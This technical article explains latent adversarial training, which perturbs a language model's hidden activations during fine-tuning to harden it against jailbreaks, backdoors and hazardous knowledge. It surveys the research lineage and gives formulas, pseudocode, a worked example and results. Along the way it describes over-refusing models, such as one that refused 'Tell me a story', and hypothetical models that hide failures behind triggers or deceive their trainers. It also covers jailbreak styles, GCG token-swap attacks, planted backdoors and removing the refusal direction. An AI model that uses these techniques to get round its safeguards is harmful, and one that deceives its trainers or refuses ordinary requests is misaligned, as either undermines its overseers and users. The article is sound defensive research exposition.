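# Latent adversarial training of language models: perturbing hidden activations to remove unwanted behaviour

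## What latent adversarial training is and where it came from

Latent adversarial training (LAT) fine-tunes a language model to behave well while an adversary, in practice a short optimisation routine, alters the model's hidden activations to make it behave badly. "Latent" refers to these activations, the numbers the model computes between its input and its output. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) applied the method to large language models in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, and Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) developed it further in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. Neither team used a language model with more than 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.

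Researchers have applied LAT to jailbreaks, unlearning and backdoors. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. Unlearning means training a model so that it no longer shows hazardous knowledge, for instance about weapons, that it may have absorbed from its training text. A backdoor, or "trojan", is behaviour that someone has implanted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Casper and colleagues, for example, planted backdoors that made their text generator produce a string of nonsense when the input contained certain keywords. In all three cases, a model can pass ordinary tests and still show the unwanted behaviour when someone finds the right input.

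### From text to activations

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. In Llama-2-7b-chat, the largest model in Casper and colleagues' experiments, each vector has 4,096 entries and there are 32 layers. In each layer, an attention step carries information between token positions, so the vector at "bank" can include information from "river" three words earlier. A small network then transforms the vector at each position separately.

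Both steps add their results to the existing vector. Each token position therefore has a running vector, which researchers call the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

An activation is the vector of numbers a model computes at a given layer and token position. The parameters, also called weights, are the multipliers that produce each layer's activations from those of the layer before. Activations change with the text, while the parameters stay fixed when people use the model. Casper and colleagues describe activations as growing more compressed and abstract from layer to layer, nearer to concepts than to wording. They tried altering both the residual stream and the intermediate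 vectors inside the attention step, and consistently got their best results from the residual stream, which is now the usual place to intervene.

As *SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) explains, developers first pre-train a model on a huge body of unlabelled text and then fine-tune it, adjusting its weights using a much smaller set of examples of the task they care about. At each training step, a program computes the loss, a number that rises as the model's output departs from the desired one. It then computes the gradient, which gives the direction to change each weight to lower the loss, and moves all the weights slightly that way. Developers use this process to turn a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and declines dangerous ones.

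The loss measures only outputs, though, and a model can produce better outputs while keeping the abilities behind the worse ones. Casper and colleagues cite extensive evidence that abilities fine-tuning seemed to have suppressed came back when researchers deleted some of the weights or fine-tuned the model again on a handful of examples. One study they cite likens fine-tuning to putting a "wrapper" around a stable set of capabilities. Sheshadri and colleagues present LAT as a response to the same literature.

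### Training on inputs that fail

Ordinary adversarial training repeatedly finds inputs on which the model fails and trains the model on them with the correct answers. It began with image classifiers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that changing the pixels too little for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel almost any picture. In one batch of altered photographs, the classifier labelled every image an ostrich.

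*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed an explanation for adversarial examples that also led to an attack requiring little computation. If a unit multiplies *n* inputs by weights of average size *m* and adds up the products, shifting each input by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the total by ε*mn*. Each shift is too small to see, but an image has so many pixels that the combined effect is large. The paper's attack therefore computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels once and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

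On handwritten digits, a network without adversarial training misclassified 89.4% of the images attacked this way. After training that gave clean and attacked images equal weight, the same kind of network misclassified 17.9%. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained networks on random pixel noise of the same size, and these still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of attacked images. Random noise barely helped, so the benefit came from searching for the worst direction. LAT papers include the same kind of control, with random noise added to the activations.

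The search is much harder for language models because words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed by small amounts. No word lies one per cent of the way from "cat" to "dog", so a gradient with respect to the text may point in a direction where there is no text at all. Trying every prompt is infeasible, since the 32,000 tokens of Llama 2's vocabulary allow about 10<sup>90</sup> different prompts of twenty tokens. Some methods use gradients as hints about which tokens to swap, but they need many trials for each prompt. A swap may also change what the sentence means, so that the "correct answer" is no longer correct. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, thought it unclear how to construct meaning-preserving word swaps without human judges to check them.

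The other difficulty, which a faster search would not solve, is that nobody can list all the inputs that cause failures. Known jailbreaks include role-play, prompts in rare languages, encoded text, very long contexts and pictures made out of letters, and developers mostly learned of each from somebody who had used it. Training against one kind of attack can leave a model vulnerable to others, or even make it more vulnerable to them. When Casper and colleagues trained an image classifier against standard pixel attacks, most of the resulting versions became more vulnerable to other kinds of attack. The problem is worse with backdoors, because the trigger can be any string the attacker chooses.

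### Moving the attack inside the model

Activations, unlike words, are continuous, so an adversary can add a small vector δ, called the perturbation, to them and use gradients to find the δ that does the most damage. A perturbation bound, ε, limits the length of δ. The training program then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well despite δ, finds a new δ for the adjusted model, and repeats the process.

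Latent adversarial training perturbs activations only during training. Casper and colleagues use the perturbations as a stand-in for inputs that no developer has thought of, and they say explicitly that they are not modelling an attacker with access to the model's activations. Many perturbed activations correspond to no possible text. This makes the search easier, because the adversary can reach the state that a backdoor's trigger would produce without finding the trigger. But it also means that some of the training effort goes into states that will never occur. The method is worthwhile only if robustness to perturbed activations carries over to real prompts.

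Casper and colleagues used an untargeted adversary, which pushes the model away from the desired response without aiming for a particular bad one. They left jailbreaks to later work and suggested that a targeted adversary, which pushes the model toward a specified bad response, might suit both jailbreaks and unlearning. Sheshadri and colleagues pursued this suggestion, arguing that untargeted adversaries don't use what developers already know about specific failures.

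### Earlier papers: accuracy, and robustness on the cheap

Perturbing hidden layers is about as old as adversarial training. Szegedy and colleagues mixed adversarial examples into the training of a small digit classifier and got its error rate below 1.2%. A comparable network had an error rate of 1.6% with a standard penalty on large weights, and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. They got the improvement only when they attacked the output of each layer and trained the layers above on the result. Attacks on the higher layers seemed to help most.

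Goodfellow and colleagues could not confirm this. They found that in networks whose activations have no upper limit, training made the activations very large, so a perturbation of fixed size no longer mattered. They concluded that it was usually better to perturb the input. Activation size is still a practical concern, because a perturbation bound means little without some idea of how large the activations are.

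Sankaranarayanan, Chellappa and colleagues (2017) were the first to do this with very deep image networks, in *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*. They wanted to improve accuracy on new images, and they describe robustness as a by-product. They also wanted to add almost no computation, so they stored the gradients from the previous batch of images at every layer and used them to perturb the current batch, rather than computing a fresh attack each time. Because the previous batch mostly showed other kinds of object, the stored gradients tended to push activations toward a wrong class. In a small test network, this raised accuracy from 39.5% to 43.3%. Adversarial training on the pixels raised it only to 40.5%, but the resulting network was slightly more robust to attack than the one trained layerwise.

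In text models, the natural target was the embedding, the token vector that enters the first layer. Miyato and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, perturbed embeddings because discrete words do not allow tiny changes. This method, embedding-space adversarial training, amounts to LAT applied to the first layer's input. They used it to classify text more accurately when labelled examples are scarce.

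Zhu and colleagues brought the idea to pre-trained transformers with FreeLB, explicitly setting security aside to study accuracy. Adversarial training tends to lower image models' accuracy on clean data, by as much as 15% on ImageNet, but several groups had seen it improve accuracy on language tasks, so there was reason to expect gains. The obstacle was running time, which multiplies when an adversary takes several gradient steps for every update of the weights. Each of those steps also yields gradients for the weights, and FreeLB applies their average in a single update, so the model trains on several perturbed versions of each example with the computation needed for one attack. On GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, the average score rose from 78.3 to 79.4 for BERT-base and from 88.5 to 88.8 for the stronger RoBERTa-large.

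Jiang and colleagues had a related worry, that a very large model fine-tuned on a small dataset will memorise it. Their method, SMART, adds a penalty to the loss for the largest change in the model's output that any small perturbation of the embeddings can cause. It helped most when there were few examples. It raised BERT-base's score from 63.5% to 71.2% on RTE, a small dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another, but only from 84.5% to 85.6% on a far larger dataset of the same kind.

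People still use these techniques, and still complain about how much computation they need. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, a competition entry on judging logical arguments, reports that FreeLB did exactly as well on a small model as a less demanding consistency penalty. The team dropped FreeLB when they moved to a larger model. None of these researchers looked for rare or dangerous behaviour, and their perturbations represented ordinary variation in language. The closest precursor that Casper and colleagues could find was by Kitada and Iyatomi, who perturbed the attention step in small text models, also to improve accuracy.

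### The forum posts: assurance against rare catastrophe

Researchers concerned with long-term AI safety arrived at internal perturbations from a different starting point. Paul Christiano argued in a 2019 essay on worst-case guarantees that good average performance is not enough for a powerful system, because a single failure could do irreversible harm. Adversarial training looked like a natural remedy, but some inputs are impossible to produce in advance. In 2018, Christiano had already suggested letting the adversary control part of the model's internal computation, provided that this did not let it trivially cause a catastrophe.

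Hubinger (2019) developed this idea at length in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, with Christiano as mentor. Hubinger's standard is "acceptable" behaviour, which allows honest mistakes and even doing nothing useful, but excludes things like deceiving the people in charge. A simple calculation shows how weak a guarantee ordinary testing gives. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably in *n* independent training steps, and that every possible failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand. The chance of at least one unacceptable act in the next *m* steps is then *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). If people use the model for as many steps as they trained it, this chance is close to one half, even assuming that use looks exactly like training.

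The problem is worse if the model can tell the two apart. Hubinger uses Christiano's example of a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored. The model can quickly check whether proposed factors are correct. An adversary in training cannot supply them, so training will never expose the failure, but someone may publish the factors one day.

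Christiano proposed relaxing the adversary's task so that it only has to describe an input that would make the model fail ("an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048"), without producing it. An overseer then judges what the model would do on such an input. Hubinger quotes two requirements for these descriptions. It must remain easy for the model to behave acceptably under all of them, and it must be easy for the adversary to find one that exposes a bad model. These requirements are in tension, because giving the adversary more freedom also makes it harder for the model to behave acceptably. The proposal also depends on an overseer who can look inside the model and understand what is there, which Hubinger identifies as the critical unsolved part.

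Jermyn (2022), in *Latent Adversarial Training*, gave the idea its present name and described it concretely enough to implement. One network, the Agent, processes an input. An adversary called the Surgeon then alters the Agent's activations ("this neuron gets +5") to raise the loss, for example by following the gradient, and training updates the Agent to do well despite the changes. In the RSA-2048 case, the Surgeon only has to find the change in activations that the factors would cause, which it can do without factoring the number. Jermyn compares the result to intrusive thoughts, in which the Surgeon forces a bad idea on the Agent and the Agent learns not to act on it.

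An unrestricted Surgeon could make any model print the word "kill" by changing activations in the last layer, and the model would learn nothing from that. Jermyn therefore wanted the Surgeon to stay away from the final layers, alter perhaps a tenth of the activations in a layer at most, and make only modest changes to them. One reader objected to the limit on the size of each change because, if the switch is a single activation that has to become very large, many small changes will not flip it, and finding a combination that does might be as hard as factoring the number. The reader proposed limiting the total change instead, which the Surgeon could concentrate in one activation or spread over many. Later work sets a limit of this kind by bounding the length of δ.

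A harder objection to answer is that training against the Surgeon rewards any change that makes the Surgeon fail, including scrambling the model's internals so that the Surgeon can no longer find the switch. Jermyn conceded that this can happen, but hoped that real robustness would be easier for training to reach. Jermyn also thought the method would come too late once a model was competently deceiving its trainers, so developers would have to use it from the start of training.

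Casper and colleagues thank all three writers, and their paper combines the two lines of work. It takes its procedure, small gradient-based perturbations under a bound, from the earlier machine-learning papers, and its aim of catching failures that nobody has foreseen from the forum. They planted backdoors first and applied LAT to the finished model, rather than following Jermyn's advice on timing. A keyword that triggers nonsense is a much easier problem than a model that is trying to hide something, and researchers have since tested the method mostly on the easier kind of problem.

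## The training procedure, step by step

In code, latent adversarial training is an ordinary fine-tuning loop with a second, shorter loop inside, which searches for the perturbation.

### The two-level objective

Casper and colleagues describe the model as two functions. The function *f* maps the input text *x* to the activations at a chosen layer, and *g* maps those activations to the output. If the program perturbs Llama-2-7b-chat after layer 8, *f* is the token lookup and the first 8 layers, and *g* is the other 24 layers and the final conversion into probabilities. The split only marks where the perturbation δ enters. The output is *g*(*f*(*x*)) without δ and *g*(*f*(*x*) + δ) with it. In this model, *f*(*x*) holds 4,096 numbers for each token position, so δ can also hold up to 4,096 numbers per position.

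The training objective is

min<sub>θ</sub> Σ max<sub>δ</sub> *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*) + δ), *y*), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where θ stands for all the weights (in *f* as well as *g*), *x* is a prompt, *y* is the desired response, *L* is the loss, and ‖δ‖ is the length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. For each training example, the inner loop looks for the δ no longer than ε that makes the loss as high as possible. The outer loop then looks for the weights that make the sum of these worst-case losses as low as possible.

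The formula comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), where δ is added to pixels rather than activations. The paper traces such problems back to the statistician Abraham Wald. Mądry and colleagues liked the formula because it defines success exactly. If the worst-case loss is low, no perturbation within the bound can make the model fail. But this holds only for the true worst case, which a program can search for but may not find.

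### Finding the perturbation

To make a model resist jailbreaks, Sheshadri and colleagues use training examples that each contain a harmful request, a harmful completion that answers it, and a harmless completion that refuses it. Their targeted adversary looks for a perturbation δ that makes the harmful completion likely.

During this search, the program appends a completion to the request and runs the model once over the whole text, so the model doesn't have to write anything. At every position the model gives a probability for each possible next token, and the program reads off the probability of each token in the completion. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole completion.

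The search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The program runs the model with the current δ, computes the gradient of the adversary's loss with respect to δ, and moves δ a small step in the direction that lowers that loss. If δ is then longer than ε, the program projects it back to the bound by multiplying it by ε/‖δ‖, which leaves its direction unchanged. The program repeats this process, keeping the model's weights fixed throughout. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), which uses LAT to stop models leaking information, uses 8 iterations. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, use 16 in their version of Sheshadri and colleagues' jailbreak defence.

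Random noise is a poor substitute for this search, as it was with pixels. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector of length ε typically has a component of only about ε/64 in any one direction, so if the model has a direction that switches refusal off, noise will barely move the activations along it. To help prevent the adversary from producing meaningless activations, Casper and colleagues clip the perturbed activations to the range between the smallest and largest unperturbed activations in the current batch.

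Sheshadri and colleagues perturb activations only at the prompt's token positions, because the adversary and the model train on the same prompt but different completions. A vector fitted to the third word of a bomb recipe would make no sense applied to the third word of a refusal. Perturbing the prompt still affects the answer, since attention in later layers carries information from the prompt to the completion.

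The inner problem has many local maxima, so a single PGD run could stop at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues tested this on image classifiers by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image. The perturbations it found were far apart and roughly at right angles to one another, but they all raised the loss by nearly the same amount, so one run does about as well as many. More steps can still strengthen the attack. One of their networks, trained against 7-step PGD, classified 50.0% of images correctly under a 7-step attack and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. These experiments perturbed pixels and used fairly small networks, so they are only indirect evidence about the activations of a language model.

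### Freezing it and updating the weights

Once the search ends, the program holds the perturbation δ fixed, computes the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the weights, and updates the weights.

The gradient is computed with δ frozen, even though changing the weights also changes which δ is worst. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation. At the exact maximum, no small shift of δ within the bound can raise the loss further. The shift caused by a tiny change in the weights therefore has no first-order effect on the loss, so the gradient with δ frozen is the right one. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum. They had neither, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in their training runs.

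For the loss itself, Sheshadri and colleagues take an existing form of refusal training and add δ to it. With *c* for the harmless completion and *r* for the harmful one, the model's loss on a harmful request is

defence loss = −log *P*(*c* | *x*, δ) − log(1 − *P*(*r* | *x*, δ))

The "toward" term, on the left, falls as the refusal becomes more likely. The "away" term falls as the harmful completion becomes less likely. The adversary's loss is the same expression with *c* and *r* swapped:

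attack loss = −log *P*(*r* | *x*, δ) − log(1 − *P*(*c* | *x*, δ))

With δ set to zero, the defence loss is plain refusal training, so any difference between the two methods comes from the inner loop.

The away term does almost nothing if *P* is the probability of the whole completion. A 50-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.8 has an overall probability of about 0.00001, and −log(1 − 0.00001) is practically zero, even though the model would readily give the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues avoid this problem in their unlearning formula by applying the term to each token separately and adding up the results. Each token then contributes 2.3 to the loss at a probability of 0.9 but only 0.01 at a probability of 0.01, so the term has little further effect once a harmful token is unlikely.

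Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, perturbed the embeddings rather than deeper activations, and could not find settings for this version that made a model robust and left it useful. They instead used log *P*(*r*) as the away term, which falls without limit as the harmful completion becomes less likely. In early experiments this term came to dominate training, and the models stopped answering ordinary requests, so they added a cut-off past which the term keeps only a thousandth of its gradient. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* uses the log(1 − *P*) form with a cut-off, ignoring any token whose log-probability is already below −5 (a probability of about 0.7%). Sheshadri and colleagues got good results without a cut-off, so the disagreement may result from other differences between the set-ups.

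A targeted adversary also departs from the two-level formula, because the attack loss is not simply the defence loss with its sign reversed. The δ that minimises the attack loss need not maximise the defence loss, so Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply. If a model could only refuse or comply, the same δ would do both. But a real model can also change the subject or produce gibberish, and a targeted adversary is not specifically optimised to cause those failures. By contrast, Assogba and colleagues write a single objective that the adversary maximises and the model minimises.

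The last part of the step is the benign loss, which the program computes on ordinary requests and always without δ. It comes in two forms. One trains the model on good answers to those requests. The other penalises any difference between the model's next-token probabilities and those of a frozen copy of the original model. In pseudocode, the whole step looks like this:

```
for each training step:
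    x, c, r  = harmful requests, harmless completions, harmful completions
    x_b, y_b = ordinary requests, good answers

    # inner loop: the weights stay fixed
    δ = 0                                  # prompt positions only
    repeat K times:
        attack = -log P(r | x, δ) - log(1 - P(c | x, δ))
        δ = δ - α * gradient of attack with respect to δ
        if length(δ) > ε:
            δ = δ * ε / length(δ)

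    # outer loop: δ stays fixed
    defence = -log P(c | x, δ) - log(1 - P(r | x, δ))
    benign  = -log P(y_b | x_b)            # no δ
    θ = θ - η * gradient of (defence + benign) with respect to θ
```

Here *K* is the number of PGD steps, and α and η are the step sizes for δ and the weights. Sheshadri and colleagues perturb several layers at once, with a separate δ and bound for each. They also warn that the program must handle invalid numbers to keep training stable. One obvious source is log(1 − *P*), which is infinite if *P* rounds to 1. Their code and trained models are public, including a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct hardened against jailbreaks.

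### A worked example

A model small enough to check by hand shows what a step achieves and what it can break. Suppose that *f* turns a harmful request into an activation with two entries, *h* = (2, 1), and that *g* computes a refusal score

*z* = *w*·*h* + *b*

with *w* = (0.6, 0.8) and *b* = 0. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, so the score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>), turns this into a probability of refusing of 0.88. To keep things simple, *f* never changes and the model can only refuse or comply. The toward and away terms are then both equal to −log *P*(refuse), and the example uses just one of them.

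The bound here is ε = 3. Adding δ to *h* changes the score by *w*·δ, so the score falls fastest in the direction opposite to *w*. If PGD starts from zero and takes steps of length 1, it reaches (−0.6, −0.8), then (−1.2, −1.6), then (−1.8, −2.4), which has a length of 3. A fourth step leads to (−2.4, −3.2), which has a length of 4, so the projection multiplies it by 3/4. This gives (−1.8, −2.4) again, and further steps don't change the result. The perturbed activation is (0.2, −1.4), its score is −1, and the probability of refusing has dropped to 0.27.

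The program freezes δ and takes one gradient step of size 1 on *w* and *b*. For this loss, the step adds (1 − *P*) times the perturbed activation to *w*, and (1 − *P*) to *b*. Since 1 − *P* is 0.731, the new values are *w* = (0.746, −0.223) and *b* = 0.731. Under the same δ, the model now refuses with probability 0.77.

That number overstates the improvement, because δ points against the old weights. A new search finds that the worst perturbation is now (−2.87, 0.86), which lowers the probability of refusing to 0.42. Before the step, the worst perturbation lowered it to 0.27, so the step made the model more robust, but by far less than the old δ suggests. On the unperturbed request the probability is still 0.88, because the changes to *w* and *b* happen to cancel out at *h*, so testing only that request would show no difference between the two models.

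For a harmless request with activation (−1, −1), the probability of refusal rises from 0.20 in the original model to 0.55 in the updated one. This is partly because the step raised *b*, which raises the refusal score of every request, harmful or not. The defence loss is computed only on requests that the model should refuse, so it does not penalise refusals of harmless ones.

The benign loss penalizes refusing the harmless request. If the program adds this loss, −log(1 − *P*(refuse)), to the same step, the weights become *w* = (0.944, −0.026) and *b* = 0.533. The table gives the probability of refusing in each case.

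| Request | Before | After one step | After one step with benign loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no perturbation | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Harmful, original δ | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Harmful, freshly optimised δ | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Harmless, no perturbation | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

The benign loss reverses nearly half of the damage to the harmless request but slightly reduces robustness. More training could improve both numbers, because the two activations are about 3.6 apart and the adversary can move the harmful one by at most 3. If ε were larger than 3.6, the adversary could move the harmful activation exactly onto the harmless one, and no choice of *w* and *b* could separate them.

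### Why the benign loss is needed

Real models fail in the same way. Xhonneux and colleagues took their benign loss from R2D2, an earlier method by Mazeika and colleagues that trains a model against attacks written in text. Xhonneux and colleagues report that, without this loss, R2D2 could produce a model that gave a stock refusal to every prompt. Such a model satisfies the defence loss, because that loss includes no requests that the model should answer. Similarly, when Mądry and colleagues trained very small image classifiers against a strong adversary, the classifiers ended up giving every image the same label.

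A benign loss preserves only the behaviour that its data cover. R2D2 included one, but the resulting model still refused more than half of 40 harmless requests that Xhonneux and colleagues wrote in the style of the harmful training data. It refused "Tell me a story" but would explain how to build a bomb if the user asked politely. Nearly all the harmful training prompts were blunt commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse blunt commands. The benign data should therefore include some harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones.

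Xhonneux and colleagues also tried a loss that needs no ordinary data. It compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, and is lowest when the refusal has gained a fixed margin over the harmful completion. The loss penalises overshooting the margin as well as falling short of it, so training does not keep pushing refusal higher. The small model Phi-3-mini answered 97.5% of the 40 harmless requests before training and 90% after training with this loss. A version trained with a benign loss answered only 65%.

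The damage can be large in LAT proper. When Assogba and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model's score on a test of following instructions fell from 84.5 to 17.4, and its fluency in answering harmful prompts fell from 99.8 to 31.6. Their printed objective has no benign term, but they also write that they followed the original training procedure, which has one, so it isn't clear that a missing benign term was the cause. With the same method, Qwen-2.5-7B's score on the instruction test fell by only 3.7 points.

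### What a step costs

Running a model over a text is a forward pass, and computing gradients afterwards is a backward pass. Ordinary fine-tuning needs one of each per example. In LAT, every PGD step needs a forward pass to measure the effect of the current δ and a backward pass to compute how to change it. Xhonneux and colleagues take 10 PGD steps, so each attack takes 20 passes. Their adversary scores only the harmful completion, whereas one that scores both completions, as in the attack loss above, has to run two texts at every step. In their count, a typical update uses 54 ordinary requests and 8 harmful ones. The ordinary requests need 54 forward passes, the toward and away terms need 16, and the attacks need 80, for a total of 150 forward passes and as many backward passes. The inner loop therefore accounts for slightly more than half of the passes.

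R2D2 has to find its attacks in text, using greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). GCG adds a string of tokens to the prompt and improves it one swap at a time. A backward pass gives only a rough indication of which swaps might help, so the program has to run the model on 512 candidate strings and keep the best one. Five rounds take 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes, or 2,570 in total, about 128 times as many as PGD. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, and counting it double lowers the ratio to about 86.

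PGD takes less compute because it doesn't need these trials. In R2D2, by the same count, more than 99% of all passes are used for the attacks. On one GPU, an update took Xhonneux and colleagues 3.2 seconds with PGD and about 26 minutes with R2D2, although R2D2's batches were four times as large. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) presents this saving as the reason for moving the attack inside the model. Perturbing a middle layer saves more compute. Neither the text nor the weights change during the search, so the program can compute *f*(*x*) once and rerun only *g*.

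Xhonneux and colleagues tested whether the inner loop could be shortened further or removed, using the small model Gemma-2B and the loss with the fixed margin. They then attacked the trained models with GCG on 40 harmful requests. Ten PGD steps cut the attack success rate by 52.5 points, from 70% to 17.5%. A single large step did at least as well, cutting it by 62.5 points, but lowered scores on tests of general ability slightly more. Training without an attack cut the success rate by only 2.5 points, or one request out of 40. The single-step result is encouraging, but it comes from one model, and single-step training can fail. When Mądry and colleagues trained image classifiers with single-step attacks and a large bound, the networks learned to handle those attacks but had no resistance to PGD.

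Using each δ more than once also saves computation. Assogba and colleagues make four weight updates for every search, and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* makes two. The worked example shows the risk. A second step against the original δ, without the benign loss, raises the probability of refusing under that δ from 0.77 to 0.87, but lowers it under a freshly optimised one from 0.42 to 0.29, close to its starting value. If the second step uses a fresh δ instead, the probability under a newly optimised one rises from 0.42 to 0.49. The example exaggerates the risk because its learning rate is 1. Assogba and colleagues use 0.00008, so the weights move much less between searches and a perturbation stays useful for longer.

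## Why robustness to perturbed activations might protect against real prompts

LAT makes a model robust to changes in its activations, but users can change only the input text. The argument for expecting LAT to help anyway can be written as one inequality.

### The argument

Let *x*′ be a prompt that nobody has found and that makes the model do something harmful. The layers after the perturbed one receive nothing of *x*′ except its activations *f*(*x*′), so whatever causes the harmful output must be present there. Suppose that *f*(*x*′) lies within ε of *f*(*x*), where *x* is a prompt in the training data. The difference *f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*) is then a permitted perturbation, and adding it to *f*(*x*) produces exactly the output that *x*′ would produce. The worst permitted perturbation must be at least as bad:

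max<sub>‖δ‖ ≤ ε</sub> *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*) + δ), *y*) ≥ *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*′)), *y*)

If training lowers the left side, the right side must be at least as low. When *y* is a refusal and the loss is −log *P*, a worst-case loss of 0.01 means the model refuses *x*′ with at least 99% probability, even if nobody has ever written *x*′ down.

The two-number model from the worked example shows which jailbreaks the inequality covers. After one training step without the benign loss, the worst perturbation of length 3 lowered the probability of refusing the harmful request at (2, 1) to 0.42. A jailbreak with activation (0.5, −1) is 2.5 away from that request, which is less than 3, so the model must refuse it with a probability of at least 0.42. The actual probability is 0.79. A jailbreak at (−2, 1) is 4 away, too far for the inequality to apply, and the model refuses it with a probability of 0.27.

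The argument works on a real model only if *f*(*x*′) lies within ε of some training prompt's activations and the search finds the worst perturbation within that radius. Both conditions must hold for the finished model, since training changes *f* as well as *g*. If training makes the activations larger, as Goodfellow and colleagues saw in their networks, a fixed radius becomes smaller relative to them.

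### Prompts outside the ball

Strictly speaking, the ball around a prompt contains no prompt of a different length. In Llama-2-7b-chat, a 12-token prompt has 12 × 4,096 activations at each layer and a 13-token prompt has 13 × 4,096, so no δ can turn one set into the other. Most known jailbreaks add text to a request, which changes its length. A string added at the end acts only through the new positions, because these models process text from left to right and the activations at earlier tokens stay the same.

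A looser version of the argument could still hold. A jailbreak may work only by changing a few features that later layers use to determine whether the model refuses, and δ may be able to imitate that change at the positions it perturbs. There is some support for this, since removing one direction in activation space, called the refusal direction, makes a model stop refusing.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, compared removing the refusal direction with a jailbreak written in text. They removed the direction from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and recorded the activations on harmful requests and their answers. They then used the unmodified model and placed up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before each request. With 32 or more examples the model often stopped refusing, but the more examples they added, the further the activations at the same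 positions moved from the steered ones. The activations were closest to the steered ones when the request had no examples before it, and in that case the model refused. The experiment used ten requests and a small model, but it suggests that a perturbation can imitate one way of defeating refusal without imitating another.

A larger ε covers more prompts, but eventually it covers harmless ones too, as it did above 3.6 in the worked example. The two requirements that Hubinger quotes from Christiano conflict in the same way. If ε is small, a trigger that works by making one activation very large may lie well outside the ball, as a reader of *Latent Adversarial Training* objected.

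### What the search misses

The inequality depends on the worst perturbation in the ball, which PGD may well miss at typical settings. For example, Assogba and colleagues set a bound of 6.0 and take 16 steps with a step size of 0.001. If these are plain gradient steps starting from zero, the gradient would need an average length of 375 for δ to reach the bound. With smaller gradients, the search stops short of the bound, and the model is never trained against perturbations in the outer part of the ball.

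### Training prompts that cover too little

Even a perfect search for adversarial perturbations protects a model only near the prompts in its training data. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that researchers have concentrated on the search and neglected this problem. A model may refuse a request with an optimised string attached, yet comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense or translates it into a less common language.

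To measure the gap, they used a diffusion language model, which can fill in blanks anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. They gave it a harmful answer and had it fill in prompts likely to precede that answer. They tested these prompts on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with and without LAT, using 100 harmful behaviours. LAT cut the success rate of GCG, the token-swapping attack used in R2D2, from 39% to 9%, but cut that of the diffusion-written prompts only from 98% to 94%.

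To fix this, they trained on such prompts, 16 for each harmful behaviour in the training set, while an adversary perturbed the embeddings. Diffusion-written prompts then succeeded 32% of the time. After training on the same prompts without an adversary, they succeeded only 23% of the time, but an attack that tries many random variations of a request succeeded 88% of the time. That attack never succeeded against the model trained with the adversary. Better data and a better search evidently fix different failures. The 32% probably understates how often unfamiliar prompts would succeed, because the same technique produced the training and test prompts.

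Hu and colleagues also found that where the training prompts lie matters more than how many there are. Training on sixteen prompts per behaviour that rarely worked as attacks produced a model that resisted 39% of attacks written by a diffusion model. Training on one effective prompt per behaviour raised this to 46%, and training on sixteen effective prompts raised it to 78%.

Allowing larger perturbations did not make up for missing prompts. The same team set no bound on the embedding perturbations and limited only the number of search steps, so in principle the adversary could reach any prompt of the same length. When the model was trained without the extra prompts, 88% of the diffusion-written attacks still succeeded.

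Hu and colleagues prove a limited guarantee for their remedy. Let τ measure the difference between the distributions of generated and real prompts, and let *M* be the largest possible loss. The average worst-case loss on real prompts then differs from the average on generated prompts by at most 2*M*τ. Nobody knows τ for real jailbreaks, and a loss such as −log *P* has no maximum unless it is capped. The guarantee also covers only an average over prompts, and an attacker can pick the worst one.

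### An empirical bet

LAT therefore relies on the empirical assumption that behaviour a model learns on perturbed activations will extend to the activations of real jailbreaks, including many that lie outside all the regions the adversary searched. Refusal training relies on a similar assumption, but mostly trains the model in states where it would already refuse. The adversary in LAT produces states in which the model is close to complying, so training on them should be more effective.

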